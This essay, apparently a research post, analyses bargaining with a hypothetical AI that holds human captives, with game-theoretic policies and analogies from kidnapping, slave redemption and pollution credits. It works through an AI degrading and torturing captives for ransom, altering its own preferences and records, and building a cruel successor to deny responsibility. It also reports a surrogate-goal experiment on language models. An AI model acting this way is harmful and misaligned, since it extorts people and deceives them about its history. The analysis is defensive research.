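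Suppose the AI has changed itself so that it enjoys its captives' suffering as much as it would enjoy owning 12 more planets. It has already spent the resources needed to degrade their conditions, so if negotiations fail, it is left with the equivalent of 12 planets, and the ransom rises to (10 + 12 + 10)/2 = 16. The AI also no longer needs to bind itself to carrying out a threat, since it would be happy to do so.

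A buyer who pays 16 ends up at −6. This is 4 better than leaving the captives with an AI that will torment them anyway, so on the no-payment baseline the deal looks like an offer. But before the AI changed itself, it would have deleted captives that nobody wanted to buy, leaving the buyer at −5. Compared with that, even paying leaves the buyer 1 worse off.

The ROSE value doesn't prevent this, because it gives the AI what it could get by acting only on its own preferences, which is now 12 minus the 2 it spends on storage and degradation. A buyer negotiating before the AI had stored anyone would have to pay 11 instead of 1. A commenter on Diffractor's earlier post saw a similar problem with equilibrium fallbacks, which give both sides an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. The AI would want to limit this change, because a taste for cruelty also makes it less willing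 to sell. At 12, the two sides have 8 to gain from a deal, but at 20 they have nothing, and the AI keeps its captives.

The LessWrong contributor who raised the problem suggested that the buyer can treat the proposal as a threat, because the AI would not have made itself sadistic if it hadn't expected the buyer to respond to incentives. Elhauge reasons the same way about people who work themselves into a rage. The argument is convincing when the AI changed itself for the sake of the sale.

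Some cruelty may be profitable even though no one chose it. Another contributor compared blackmail to the poison of certain frogs, which does nothing directly for the frog but makes it harmful to eat. No frog decided to become poisonous. Suppose a thousand AIs acquire different tastes by accident, and the cruel ones collect larger ransoms and can afford to make more copies of themselves. Before long, most AIs that hold captives will be cruel, though none of them decided to be. If we look only for a decision to extort, we will wrongly conclude that they are all making offers.

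A better test is whether the cruelty would exist if buyers had never paid. The AIs that became cruel by accident would still have been cruel, and a policy of refusing to pay would not have helped their captives. Most of the copies would not have been cruel. An AI might also build a cruel successor and shut itself down, so that the successor could truthfully deny that it had ever changed its preferences. By this test the successor is still making a threat, because its builder would not have made it cruel without the prospect of a ransom.

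This resolves the fourth case in principle, but a buyer would rarely have the evidence to apply it. The AI controls the records of its own history and can alter them as easily as it can alter its preferences. If the baseline were unharmed storage, the buyer would only need to find out whether the captives were suffering, not why. But a buyer who refused every threat under that definition would also refuse the accidental sadist, even though refusing could not have deterred it.

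## Whether refusing to pay removes the reason to degrade

Whichever baseline is right, a buyer may care more about preventing the suffering than about what to call the AI's proposal. In the example, the AI degrades its captives only because this raises their price from 5 to 10. If no buyer would ever pay more for captives in worse condition, the AI would gain nothing by spending a planet to degrade them, so it presumably wouldn't do it.

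Refusing to pay removes the AI's reason to degrade its captives only if several conditions hold. The AI must predict what the buyer will do before it decides how to treat the captives, and the buyer must keep to its policy while they suffer. Other buyers must refuse too, or the AI will sell to them instead. The AI must also have no other reason to make its captives miserable, such as enjoying it or saving on their upkeep. And the buyer must be able to tell deliberate degradation from cheap upkeep, or it won't know which captives its policy covers.

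### Three ways to refuse

A buyer with a price cap pays no more for degraded captives than for unharmed ones, so in the example it never pays more than 5. Degrading the captives would then cut the AI's profit from 4 to 3, as in the earlier comparison of buyers.

Under a boycott, which is stricter, the buyer still pays 5 for unharmed captives but won't buy degraded ones at any price. If an AI degrades its captives, it sells nothing and loses the 2 it has spent.

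The buyer could also decide at random whether to pay. Suppose it pays 10 for degraded captives with probability *q* and otherwise walks away for good. The AI expects to make 10*q* − 2 by degrading them, which is less than 4 if *q* is below 0.6. If the AI asks for a lower price *p*, the buyer can accept with any probability below 6/*p*. It could accept a price of 8 with a probability just under 0.75, and always accept a price under 6.

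| Buyer's policy on degraded captives | AI's profit from degrading (4 if it doesn't) | Buyer's position if the AI degrades them anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Price cap of 5 | 3 | 5 if the AI accepts the cap, −10 if it doesn't |
| Pay 10 half the time | 3 on average | −5 on average |
| Boycott | −2 | −10 |

The price cap looks best here, because it deters the AI and may still free the captives if deterrence fails. But under the cap, an AI that degrades the captives loses only the 1 unit it spends on doing so. If it could degrade them for almost nothing, as it might with stored minds, the cap would give it almost no reason to hold back, whereas under a boycott it would still lose the whole sale.

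Leaving the decision to chance works only if a refusal ends the talks. A buyer who accepts half the time will accept at least one of two demands three quarters of the time, so an AI that can ask twice makes 5.5 on average. If it could ask ten times, the buyer would have to accept each demand less than 9% of the time to remove the AI's reason to degrade conditions.

### When other buyers pay

Suppose the AI sells to one buyer at random and can adjust its price to that buyer's policy. Let *f* be the share of buyers who will pay the full 10. If all the others use a price cap, degradation pays when

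10*f* + 5(1 − *f*) − 2 > 4, that is, when *f* > 0.2.

If the others boycott degraded captives instead, it pays when

10*f* − 2 > 4, that is, when *f* > 0.6.

So a boycott can work with three times as many full payers as a price cap can. The difference is greater if the AI loses nothing by degrading conditions, because the boycott's threshold then falls from 60% to 50%, while the price cap's falls from 20% to zero. A single full payer among a million capped buyers would then give the AI a reason to hurt all its captives.

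An AI that can choose its customer needs far fewer full payers. If it sells to the highest bidder, one can be enough, whatever the other civilisations do. In an open auction against capped buyers, however, a lone full payer could win by bidding slightly more than 5, which is too little to make degrading the captives worthwhile. The AI would do better to find that buyer and hold out for 10. Suppose each civilisation independently has a 1% chance of being a full payer, and the AI will find any full payer it can reach. Degrading the captives is then worthwhile once the AI can reach 23 civilisations if the rest use a cap, or 92 if the rest boycott.

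Buyers who all care about the captives also have a reason to let someone else pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes this problem for an extortionist who threatens several targets with the same values, where each target may hold out in the hope that the others will give in. Once the AI has degraded its captives, a civilisation that waits while another pays ends up at 10 without spending anything. If everyone waits, the AI sells nothing, which makes degradation less attractive to it. But the captives suffer in the meantime, and the AI's plan succeeds if even one buyer loses patience and pays.

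Buyers could try to prevent this by agreeing to punish anyone who pays. A member who pays 10 planets for degraded captives ends up at 0 instead of −10, so the penalty would have to be worth more than 10 planets to deter payment. The other members might also be reluctant to punish someone who had just ended the captives' suffering.

### Whether the AI would believe a compassionate buyer

A buyer who cares enough about the captives to pay for them will find it hard to refuse. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, analyses a similar sequence of moves. A superintelligent AI decides whether to trade with humans or steal from them, and the humans then decide whether to punish theft. They will punish it only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it, and an AI that expects them to tolerate theft will steal. A boycott fails for the same reason if the buyer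 decides whether to pay only after the AI has worsened the captives' conditions. The buyer is then better off paying, and an AI that foresees this will worsen them.

A buyer who expects to deal with more such AIs has a better reason to refuse than one who will only ever meet one and so gains nothing from its reputation. The buyer loses 10 by refusing now. If its reputation then deters later AIs, it gains 5 on each later purchase, ending up at 5 instead of 0. It would need at least three more purchases to come out ahead, and more if it cares less about the future than the present.

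The buyer could instead make itself unable to pay above a fixed limit. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests that powerful AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents with instructions that others can audit. A buyer with that technology could have such an agent buy for it, with a limit of 5 that nobody could raise afterwards.

The limit would deter other AIs only if they could find out whether the buyer had kept to it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that outsiders can check afterwards from what the parties did, so that a court or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce them. A price cap is such a commitment if sales are public and the buyer can't pay the other 5 in secret. A policy of accepting some of the time looks harder to check, since a buyer who gave in could say that chance had decided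 it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest public sources of randomness for such cases, which the buyer could use to show that it had not cheated.

The AI can also make commitments. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, there is no obvious solution even when both sides can simulate each other perfectly. The extortionist might not threaten because it foresees that the target will refuse, or the target might give in because it foresees that the extortionist will commit itself to carrying out the threat. DiGiovanni describes how both sides could lose if two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. In the captives' case, the AI might lock itself into selling for no less than 10 while the buyer locks itself into paying no more than 5. The AI would then lose 2, and the captives would go on suffering.

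If only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may have the advantage. When an AI can predict a buyer who can't predict it, the AI can see the buyer's commitments, but the buyer can't see the AI's. A buyer might therefore benefit from being transparent to an AI they don't understand.

A price cap should be easier to believe than a boycott. It doesn't require a compassionate buyer to abandon anyone, since the buyer can keep offering 5 for as long as the captives suffer. Once the captives are suffering, the AI has already spent its 2, so it gains by accepting. If it says it would rather have nothing, the buyer has good reason to doubt it, unless the AI can commit itself to refusing or expects to sell to others who are watching. But the AI can reason the same way about the buyer. A buyer who could end the suffering by paying 10 gains by doing so, and the longer the talks last, the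 more the captives suffer.

### When refusal makes things worse

If a boycott fails, the captives pay for it. Suppose the buyer thinks that a boycott would deter the AI with probability *r*. If it works, the buyer gets unharmed captives and ends up at 5, and if it doesn't, the buyer ends up at −10. A buyer who always pays ends up at 0, so the boycott is better on average when

5*r* − 10(1 − *r*) > 0, that is, when *r* > 2/3.

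The calculation includes the captives' welfare only as far as the buyer cares about it. The captives might reasonably want more than a two-thirds chance that the plan would work.

Refusing every purchase would keep any AI from profiting from captives, but an AI that expects no sales deletes its captives, which leaves the buyer at −5. The buyer therefore has to remain willing to buy captives while refusing to reward cruelty.

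Refusing to pay may not stop an AI from degrading its captives if it has other reasons to be cruel. An AI that valued its captives' suffering as much as owning more than 6 extra planets would rather keep and hurt them than sell them unharmed for 5 planets, so refusing to pay would not help them.

Cheap upkeep is a harder case because it can look exactly like degradation. Suppose decent conditions cost the AI *d* more than miserable ones. A capped buyer pays 5 either way, so the AI has no reason to spend anything on comfort. A buyer who refuses to pay for any suffering captive, whatever the cause, gives the AI a reason to spend *d*. The AI then makes 4 − *d* by keeping its captives in decent conditions, so it will do so if *d* is below 4 and delete them if *d* is higher. The buyer could make an exception for captives whose decent upkeep would be very expensive, but then every AI would have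 a reason to claim that its captives qualify.

### Whether lasting damage restrains the AI

Even without a policy of refusal, an AI might hold back from worsening its captives' conditions to avoid damaging what it has to sell. Thompson makes a related argument about an AI so powerful that humans can neither punish it nor escape from it. If the AI is patient and wants what humans produce, it has what economists call an encompassing interest in them. It takes only some of their output and leaves them enough to stay productive, because taking everything today would leave less to take tomorrow. A short-sighted AI has no such reason for restraint.

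The captives produce nothing, and the AI only needs to preserve their value until it sells them. Even before the sale it has little reason to be careful, because by the earlier calculation it could destroy almost 8 of their 10 units of value and still do better than if it had left them alone.

A buyer could strengthen the restraint by lowering its cap to half of what the captives are worth once free. Worsening their conditions would then fail to raise the price, and any damage would lower it. This wouldn't help much with stored minds, because the AI could run one copy in misery to get the buyer's attention and deliver an untouched copy after the sale.

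Thompson also considers an AI with no lasting stake in humans. The humans can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would leave nothing worth stealing, so a patient AI pays them in advance for goods it would otherwise take. Captives have no such power, but a buyer who can offer the AI further business can threaten to withhold it. An AI that hopes to sell a thousand groups of captives, one after another, has more to lose from a boycott than an AI with a single group.

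### Giving the AI something harmless to threaten

These policies are all meant to make cruelty unprofitable. Another approach lets the AI profit but directs its threats at something that doesn't matter. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017 and called such a target a surrogate goal.

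In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears death threats from Bob. She changes her preferences so that she also cares strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. If this works, Bob will threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. Alice may still hand over her money, since she now dreads the sphere. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he will make the sphere instead of killing her.

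A buyer of captives could do the same. Suppose the buyer comes to dislike the sphere as much as it dislikes the captives' suffering, and the sphere costs the AI 0.9 to make, while degrading the captives would cost 1. The AI stores the captives unharmed, makes the sphere, and offers to melt it down and free the captives for 10. The AI earns 8.1 this way instead of 8, so it prefers the sphere. The buyer pays as much as before, but nobody has suffered. If the talks fail, the captives stay in storage unharmed, which is worth 0 instead of −10 by the buyer's original values.

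The AI still has a reason to extort, and Baumann says that surrogate goals don't prevent the loss of resources. But they may provoke less resistance than a boycott, because they don't make the AI worse off. A buyer's commitment to refuse does, so the AI might punish the buyer for making it, most obviously by hurting the captives. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying tougher measures, so that any punishment for those measures also falls on the surrogate.

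The plan could fail because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the threatener may know things about its own costs that the target doesn't. If the AI can degrade a stored mind for almost nothing, it won't spend 0.9 on platinum instead. The buyer could choose a surrogate that costs the AI less to threaten, or promise to give in more readily to threats against the surrogate, but that promise makes extortion more profitable.

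The AI also has to believe that the buyer cares about the sphere. People usually infer what others value from how they behave, and a civilisation that has spent centuries helping captives plainly cares about captives. To show that it cared about platinum spheres, it would have to spend resources preventing them, which is a waste by its original values. Baumann hopes that advanced AI systems could make their goals transparent enough to avoid this waste. In a 2025 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld thought such transparency seemed unattainable when people make the decisions in their own heads.

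If there are several buyers, they all need to adopt the same surrogate. Suppose ten civilisations care about the captives and each adopts a different surrogate. The AI can then pressure all ten at once by hurting the captives, but only one at a time by making a sphere, so it may still hurt the captives.

### A test on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning their own money. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to pay for damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version and to burn the same amount of cash in the surrogate version.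 A model with a perfect surrogate goal would give in to both threats equally often.

Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly, but two other methods did much better. One was fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained a model further on examples of the responses they wanted. In the other, the model first decided whether it faced a surrogate threat, then translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogates. The researchers separated these steps partly because a model that knew it was facing a surrogate threat might refuse, since nothing bad would happen to the user. A civilisation that had taught itself to fear platinum might refuse for the same reason.

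Fine-tuning matched the models' original responses most closely. The three-step method was a close second and had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 separate scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

These results are encouraging about whether a designer can give a system a surrogate goal, but the models were old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) and could only give in or refuse. Some tended to refuse every threat, so the researchers adjusted the prompt to get more varied behaviour. They also had to tell the models to ignore pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, because by default even strong models often gave in to these. The threats were fixed in advance rather than chosen by an extortionist, so the experiment could not show whether an extortionist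 would switch to the harmless threat.

### Agreeing on what happens if talks fail

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the way two sides bargain that leaves both better off no matter how they would have bargained without it. Other kinds change what happens when the two sides can't agree, without changing either side's goals.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) deals with computer programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, each proposes some less destructive outcomes, and they adopt one that both proposed. DiGiovanni describes a version that leaves neither side worse off than if it had given in completely. Suppose the AI has degraded its captives and insists on 10, while the buyer insists on 5. They could agree that the captives then go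 free, the buyer gives up 10, the AI receives 5, and the other 5 is destroyed. The buyer ends up at 0, as if it had paid the whole ransom, and the AI makes 3, as if it had accepted the cap. The AI would still have done better to leave the captives unharmed and sell them for 5.

But with this agreement in place, neither side loses anything by being stubborn. The AI gets 10 from a buyer who gives in and 5 from one who doesn't, so it may as well always demand 10, and the buyer may as well always offer 5. DiGiovanni expects agents to join such agreements only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. To make this precise, he considers requiring an agent's demands to be the same as if the other side had not joined, or the same as if the agent had known beforehand that the other side would not join. He considers it an open question whether the second condition is necessary.

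*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for agreements that preserve the original incentives. The two sides agree to play a copy of their game in which every outcome is at least as good for both as the matching outcome in the original. The relative stakes are the same, so they should play the copy as they would have played the original. In tests on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, such agreements were available much more often when the players could also pay each other.

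However, payments don't help with a dispute like the one over the captives. Suppose the captives are already degraded and each side can be firm or flexible. The price is 10 if only the AI is firm, 5 if only the buyer is firm, and 7.5 if both are flexible. If both are firm, there is no sale. Leaving aside what the AI has already spent, the two sides' payoffs add up to 10 whenever there is a sale, so one side can get a better sale only at the other's expense. When both are firm, the payoffs add up to −10. Improving only that outcome would make it less risky to be firm.

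Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to bring in an outsider. The AI and the buyer agree that if both are firm, the AI will free the captives anyway and the buyer will pay the outsider 20. The buyer then ends up at −10 and the AI at 0, the same as if the talks had failed, so both have the same reasons as before to be firm or flexible. In return, the outsider pays them in advance. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that both will be firm, it expects to receive 2 on average, so it could pay the AI and the buyer 1 each.

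The captives go free in every case if both sides can bind themselves to the agreement. But the AI can still get 10 for captives it has degraded, so the agreement does not remove its reason to degrade them before the talks begin.

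## What ransom, slave redemption and pollution payments show

A price cap or a boycott protects captives only if captors respond to what they expect to earn. Nobody has tested this on an AI that holds humans. But people have long paid kidnappers to release hostages, slave traders to free slaves and factories to destroy pollution, and researchers have studied whether these payments led to more of the harm. The data on kidnapping are the most extensive, but they mostly record whether captors take or kill people, not whether they hurt them to raise the price. Chemical plants in Russia provide the clearest evidence of sellers making a harm worse so that others will pay them to fix it.

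### Whether paying ransoms leads to more kidnappings

In 2012 David Cohen, a US Treasury official, claimed that kidnappers preferred not to take Americans or Britons because they knew that neither government would pay. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this idea on terrorist kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. Their statistical model estimates the underlying rate of kidnappings, when it shifted, and how it responded to earlier concessions to terrorists, which include released prisoners as well as money. Between 2001 and 2013, these concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period, the figure was 26% to 57%.

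The first group was the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they make no concessions. The second was the rest of the European Union. The third, which overlaps with the second, was ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Canada. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reports how often the kidnappers gained anything.

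| Hostages' nationality | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The countries' policies differ more than their records of concessions to kidnappers. Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often for Americans than for citizens of the ten paying countries. Other governments made some of those concessions, but the US government also broke its own rule. In the 1980s, it secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. As the arms arrived, the kidnappers released individual hostages and took new ones to trade.

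Brandt and colleagues estimate that the US and UK, by holding to their policies after 2001, avoided an 87% rise in the median rate at which terrorists kidnapped their citizens. The estimate compares what happened with a modelled history in which the two countries paid ransoms, so it depends on the model's accuracy. Ransoms and kidnappings could both have risen for some other reason. Jenkins mentions that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

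Simple counts show no sign that the US policy, in place since 1973, has deterred kidnappings. Jenkins found 356 kidnappings of US nationals in the Global Terrorism Database, with 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 between 2010 and 2016. Americans were the most frequent victims over the whole period, ahead of the British (149 cases), the French (143) and the Germans (108). New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

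Neither count adjusts for how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. Comparing countries could also miss the effect of ransoms. Jenkins cites a 2015 study from West Point, the US military academy, in which Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton concluded that jihadists often seize whoever happens to be within reach. If so, a French ransom might encourage them to take more Westerners of every nationality, without putting the French at greater risk than Americans. Loertscher and Milton accept that ransoms may have encouraged kidnapping in general. The counts therefore suggest that refusing to pay doesn't protect a country's own citizens, but they can't show whether everyone would be safer if all countries refused.

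Kidnappings in South America around 1970 show how a captor can get around one party's refusal. Brazil's government gave in repeatedly, and the demands grew from the release of 15 prisoners for the US ambassador in 1969 to 40 for the German ambassador in 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. Argentina's government refused, so guerrillas there turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's government refused too, but the kidnappings continued, many of them for publicity, with no demand.

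By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins thinks this was mainly because the authorities had suppressed the groups responsible, and he considers catching kidnappers more effective than any policy on ransoms. But Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally did not curb kidnappings. A buyer in another galaxy presumably couldn't arrest an AI, so it would have to rely on refusing to pay, which Jenkins considers less effective.

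A policy of refusing to pay might still deter an AI better than it deters human kidnappers. Jenkins gives three reasons why it might not deter kidnappers: they may not know about it, believe it, or care about it. An AI that could predict the buyer accurately would know whether the policy was real, so the first two reasons would not apply. The third might still apply, because an AI with another customer has no reason to care about one buyer's boycott, just as criminals who expect a ransom from the victim's family have no reason to care what the government will do.

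### What happens to hostages whose governments refuse

There is stronger evidence that refusing to pay ransom endangers people already in captivity. According to New America, 81% of non-British EU hostages held by jihadists were freed, compared with 25% of American and 33% of British hostages. In Syria, ISIS released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners.

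Jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans, whose government was bombing ISIS and had fought wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But hostility probably doesn't explain everything, because jihadists view France similarly and released French hostages much more often. France also changed its approach in 2010, when President Sarkozy decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after a failed rescue that year. However, at least five of those twelve hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisal for actual or threatened raids, and France still paid some ransoms, so the deaths are poor evidence of the effect of refusing to pay.

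A rough calculation compares the two effects. Suppose that Brandt and colleagues are right, and that for every 100 Americans jihadists took under a policy of refusing ransoms, they would have taken 187 under a policy of paying. At Loertscher and Milton's rates, they would execute 47 of the 100. If paying lowered the execution rate for Americans to that for other Westerners, they would execute about 22 of the 187. Paying would therefore lead to fewer executions, despite many more kidnappings, as long as it brought the execution rate below about 25%. It might not do so if the captors killed mainly out of hatred.

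This leaves out the ordeal of the 87 extra hostages and what the captors did with the money. How much groups relied on ransoms varied. Ransoms made up no more than an estimated 4% of ISIS's income in 2014, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, but Jenkins describes them as a principal source of funds for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen.

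The hostage data suggest that a buyer's boycott would endanger the present captives. They don't show how often a boycott would stop captors from worsening captives' conditions, because a government that refuses ransoms refuses them for every hostage, however the kidnappers have treated them. The data also include no test of a price cap.

### Hurting hostages to raise the price

Hardly anyone seems to have measured whether captors treat hostages worse when they expect cruelty to bring in more money. The closest study may be *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, Vannini and Mccannon, 2012), which analysed every kidnapping for ransom in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 to find out what determined how long it lasted. The ability to pay and the cost of the abduction both affected duration, while policies meant to deter kidnapping had mixed effects. Longer captivity is worse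 for the hostage, but it is a poor measure of deliberate cruelty, since a kidnapper may hold someone for months simply because the two sides are still haggling.

More recent research has not settled what captors want. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* reviews studies of victims' experiences, hostages' fates, negotiating strategies and no-concessions policies, but concludes that much remains unknown about why violent groups start kidnapping.

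Jenkins does describe one way captors use cruelty as leverage. When kidnappers hold several people, there is always a worry that they will kill some to make the others' families or governments pay quickly. He thinks terrorists have sometimes killed American hostages partly to pressure other countries whose citizens they held.

An AI with a thousand captives could do something similar by torturing ten it never meant to sell, to raise the price of the other 990. A boycott of degraded captives would not prevent this, because the captives on sale would be unharmed. A cap on the price of every captive would remove the AI's reason to torture the ten, if buyers kept to the cap after seeing what had happened to them.

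The tactic also endangers captives whose only possible buyer is known never to pay. The AI can't sell them, so it loses no ransom by harming them to pressure other buyers. The same incentive may partly explain why American hostages have fared so badly, although the data don't show how much is due to the captors' hostility instead.

### Buying slaves' freedom in Sudan

Human Rights Watch's *Slavery and Slave Redemption in the Sudan* (2002) describes how government-backed militias raided Dinka villages in the south and enslaved people during Sudan's civil war. In October 1995, the charity Christian Solidarity International began buying slaves to free them. John Eibner, one of its officials, wrote in Middle East Quarterly that it had freed 15,447 people by October 1999. The Mail & Guardian put the price at about $50 each, the price of two goats.

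Critics feared that redemption money would lead to more raids. In the 1980s the raiders had seemed to be after cattle first and slaves second, and Human Rights Watch warned that foreign money could make abduction their main purpose. UNICEF argued that redemption enlarged the market for slaves. An article in *The Atlantic Monthly* in 1999 suggested that fraud was widespread among the middlemen who brought slaves to the charity and among people who pretended to be slaves. Middle East Forum's *Chattel Slavery in Sudan* defends the redemptions and argues that the critics have failed to make their case.

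The defenders have a point, because Human Rights Watch described a risk and had not measured an effect. Measuring it would require knowing how many people the raiders took, and what slaves sold for, before and after 1995. A single price of $50 doesn't show whether prices had gone up. But if there was much fraud, the number of people freed is also uncertain, so the defenders can't prove their case either.

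Without good data, economists have relied on models. Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analysed redemption in terms of supply and demand in a chapter of *Buying Freedom* (2007). Redeemers add to demand, which raises the price of slaves. At the higher price, slave owners buy fewer people, but traders have more reason to capture more. In this model, when redeemers buy ten people's freedom, traders enslave at most ten more, and probably fewer, so redemption does not increase the total number of people in slavery.

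Macmillan's *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, a textbook example with invented numbers, shows how buying slaves to free them can lead to more captures. Owners at first buy 1,000 slaves at $15 each. When redeemers enter the market, the price rises to $30. Owners now buy only 600, but traders increase the supply to 2,200, and the redeemers free the other 1,600. Of those, 1,200 would never have been enslaved at the old price, so the number of people in slavery falls by only 400. In a companion example, *Slave Redemption Works Best When the Supply Curve for Slaves Is Perfectly Inelastic*, traders cannot supply more slaves at any price. The price rises to $50, owners buy only 200, and the redeemers free 800 people without causing any new captures.

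In both cases, slavery falls by the number of slaves that owners stop buying. If an AI sells only to rescuers, there are no owners to outbid, so this benefit disappears. If the AI captures or copies people to meet the rescuers' demand, each sale gives it a reason to produce another captive.

The supply-and-demand model assumes that traders and buyers find each other at once. Rogers and Swinnerton (2004), in *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, drop this assumption and find that redemption need not raise the price. It can reduce the number of people who end up in slavery while increasing the number captured, presumably because redeemers reach some captives before any owner does. Someone who counted only slaves would call the programme a success, even though raiders had captured more people.

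These models are about how many people traders capture. They treat all slaves as alike, with one price for everyone, so they can't show whether a trader would starve or beat a slave to make a redeemer pay more.

### Factories that made more waste gas

The Russian plants earned their money through Joint Implementation, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A project in one industrialised country could earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to another country, which could then emit more itself. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, examined projects across the scheme, including three at two chemical sites in Russia.

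The sites made a refrigerant and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). Making the refrigerant creates a waste gas called HFC-23, and some SF6 escapes as waste during manufacture. Under the treaty's rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of SF6 as 23,900. Burning the gases is cheap, so a plant could earn far more in credits than it spent, and still more by producing extra waste gas to burn.

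Two of the projects at first calculated credits with a method that included safeguards against generating extra waste gas to earn more credits. In June 2011, they dropped the safeguards and applied the change retroactively from January 2010. Credits were then selling for more than €10 each. Waste gas generation at both projects rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011, to levels the plants had never reached before. The third project, which dealt only with SF6, never had any safeguards, and its waste gas also rose well above historical levels. At one plant, the proportion of SF6 that became waste rose from 2% to 16.9%, according to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015).

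Most of the increase came from the plants generating more waste per tonne of product, which is hard to explain by growing demand for refrigerant. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the projects received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66% to 79% of all the credits they earned in the periods without safeguards.

The pollution payments are closer than the kidnapping data to showing what the AI in the example would do. The plants controlled how much waste they produced, and others paid them according to how much of it they removed. While the safeguards were in force, they worked much like a price cap, because a plant had little to gain from producing more waste. Waste rose at all four production lines, each time when extra waste became profitable.

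The evidence for a motive is still circumstantial. Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing, and a Russian expert, Michael Yulkin, rejected the accusation. But similar plants behaved the same way under the Clean Development Mechanism, the parallel scheme for developing countries. Schneider's earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that those plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it.

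A later study of that mechanism by the think tank Resources for the Future was more favourable. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that some projects earned too many credits and others too few, and that the errors may have cancelled out. That would justify the scheme's total, but not the credits each plant received. The projects with too many credits had raised their production between 2001 and 2004, the years the scheme used to set their baselines. Whatever their reasons, they gained in the same way as an AI that mistreats its captives for years before a buyer decides what treatment is normal.

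The Russian projects also show how hard it can be to establish a baseline from a seller's records. In their original documents, the projects reported that the sites had already been burning some of their HFC-23 before the scheme began. In the 2011 revisions, they reported that the sites had burned none, which entitled the projects to more credits. One auditing firm confirmed the first account and another confirmed the second. In some periods, the projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated, and the auditor did not object.

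This case differs from the captives' in two important ways. The plants burned the extra gas, so it did not reach the atmosphere. The damage came from the buyers of the credits, who could emit more because of a reduction that had not taken place. But a captive suffers from the moment the AI starts to hurt her, even if the sale goes through. The plants also took the market price for their credits and did not have to bargain, so their behaviour is not evidence of whether a buyer could hold out against a seller who insisted on more.

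After the problems with HFC-23 became public, the European Union banned the use of credits for destroying the gas in its emissions trading scheme. The ban removed a reason to produce extra waste gas, but also a reason to burn the ordinary amount, which plants usually release into the air unless they are required or paid to burn it. Similarly, a buyer who refused to pay for any captives would also remove a reason to free them.
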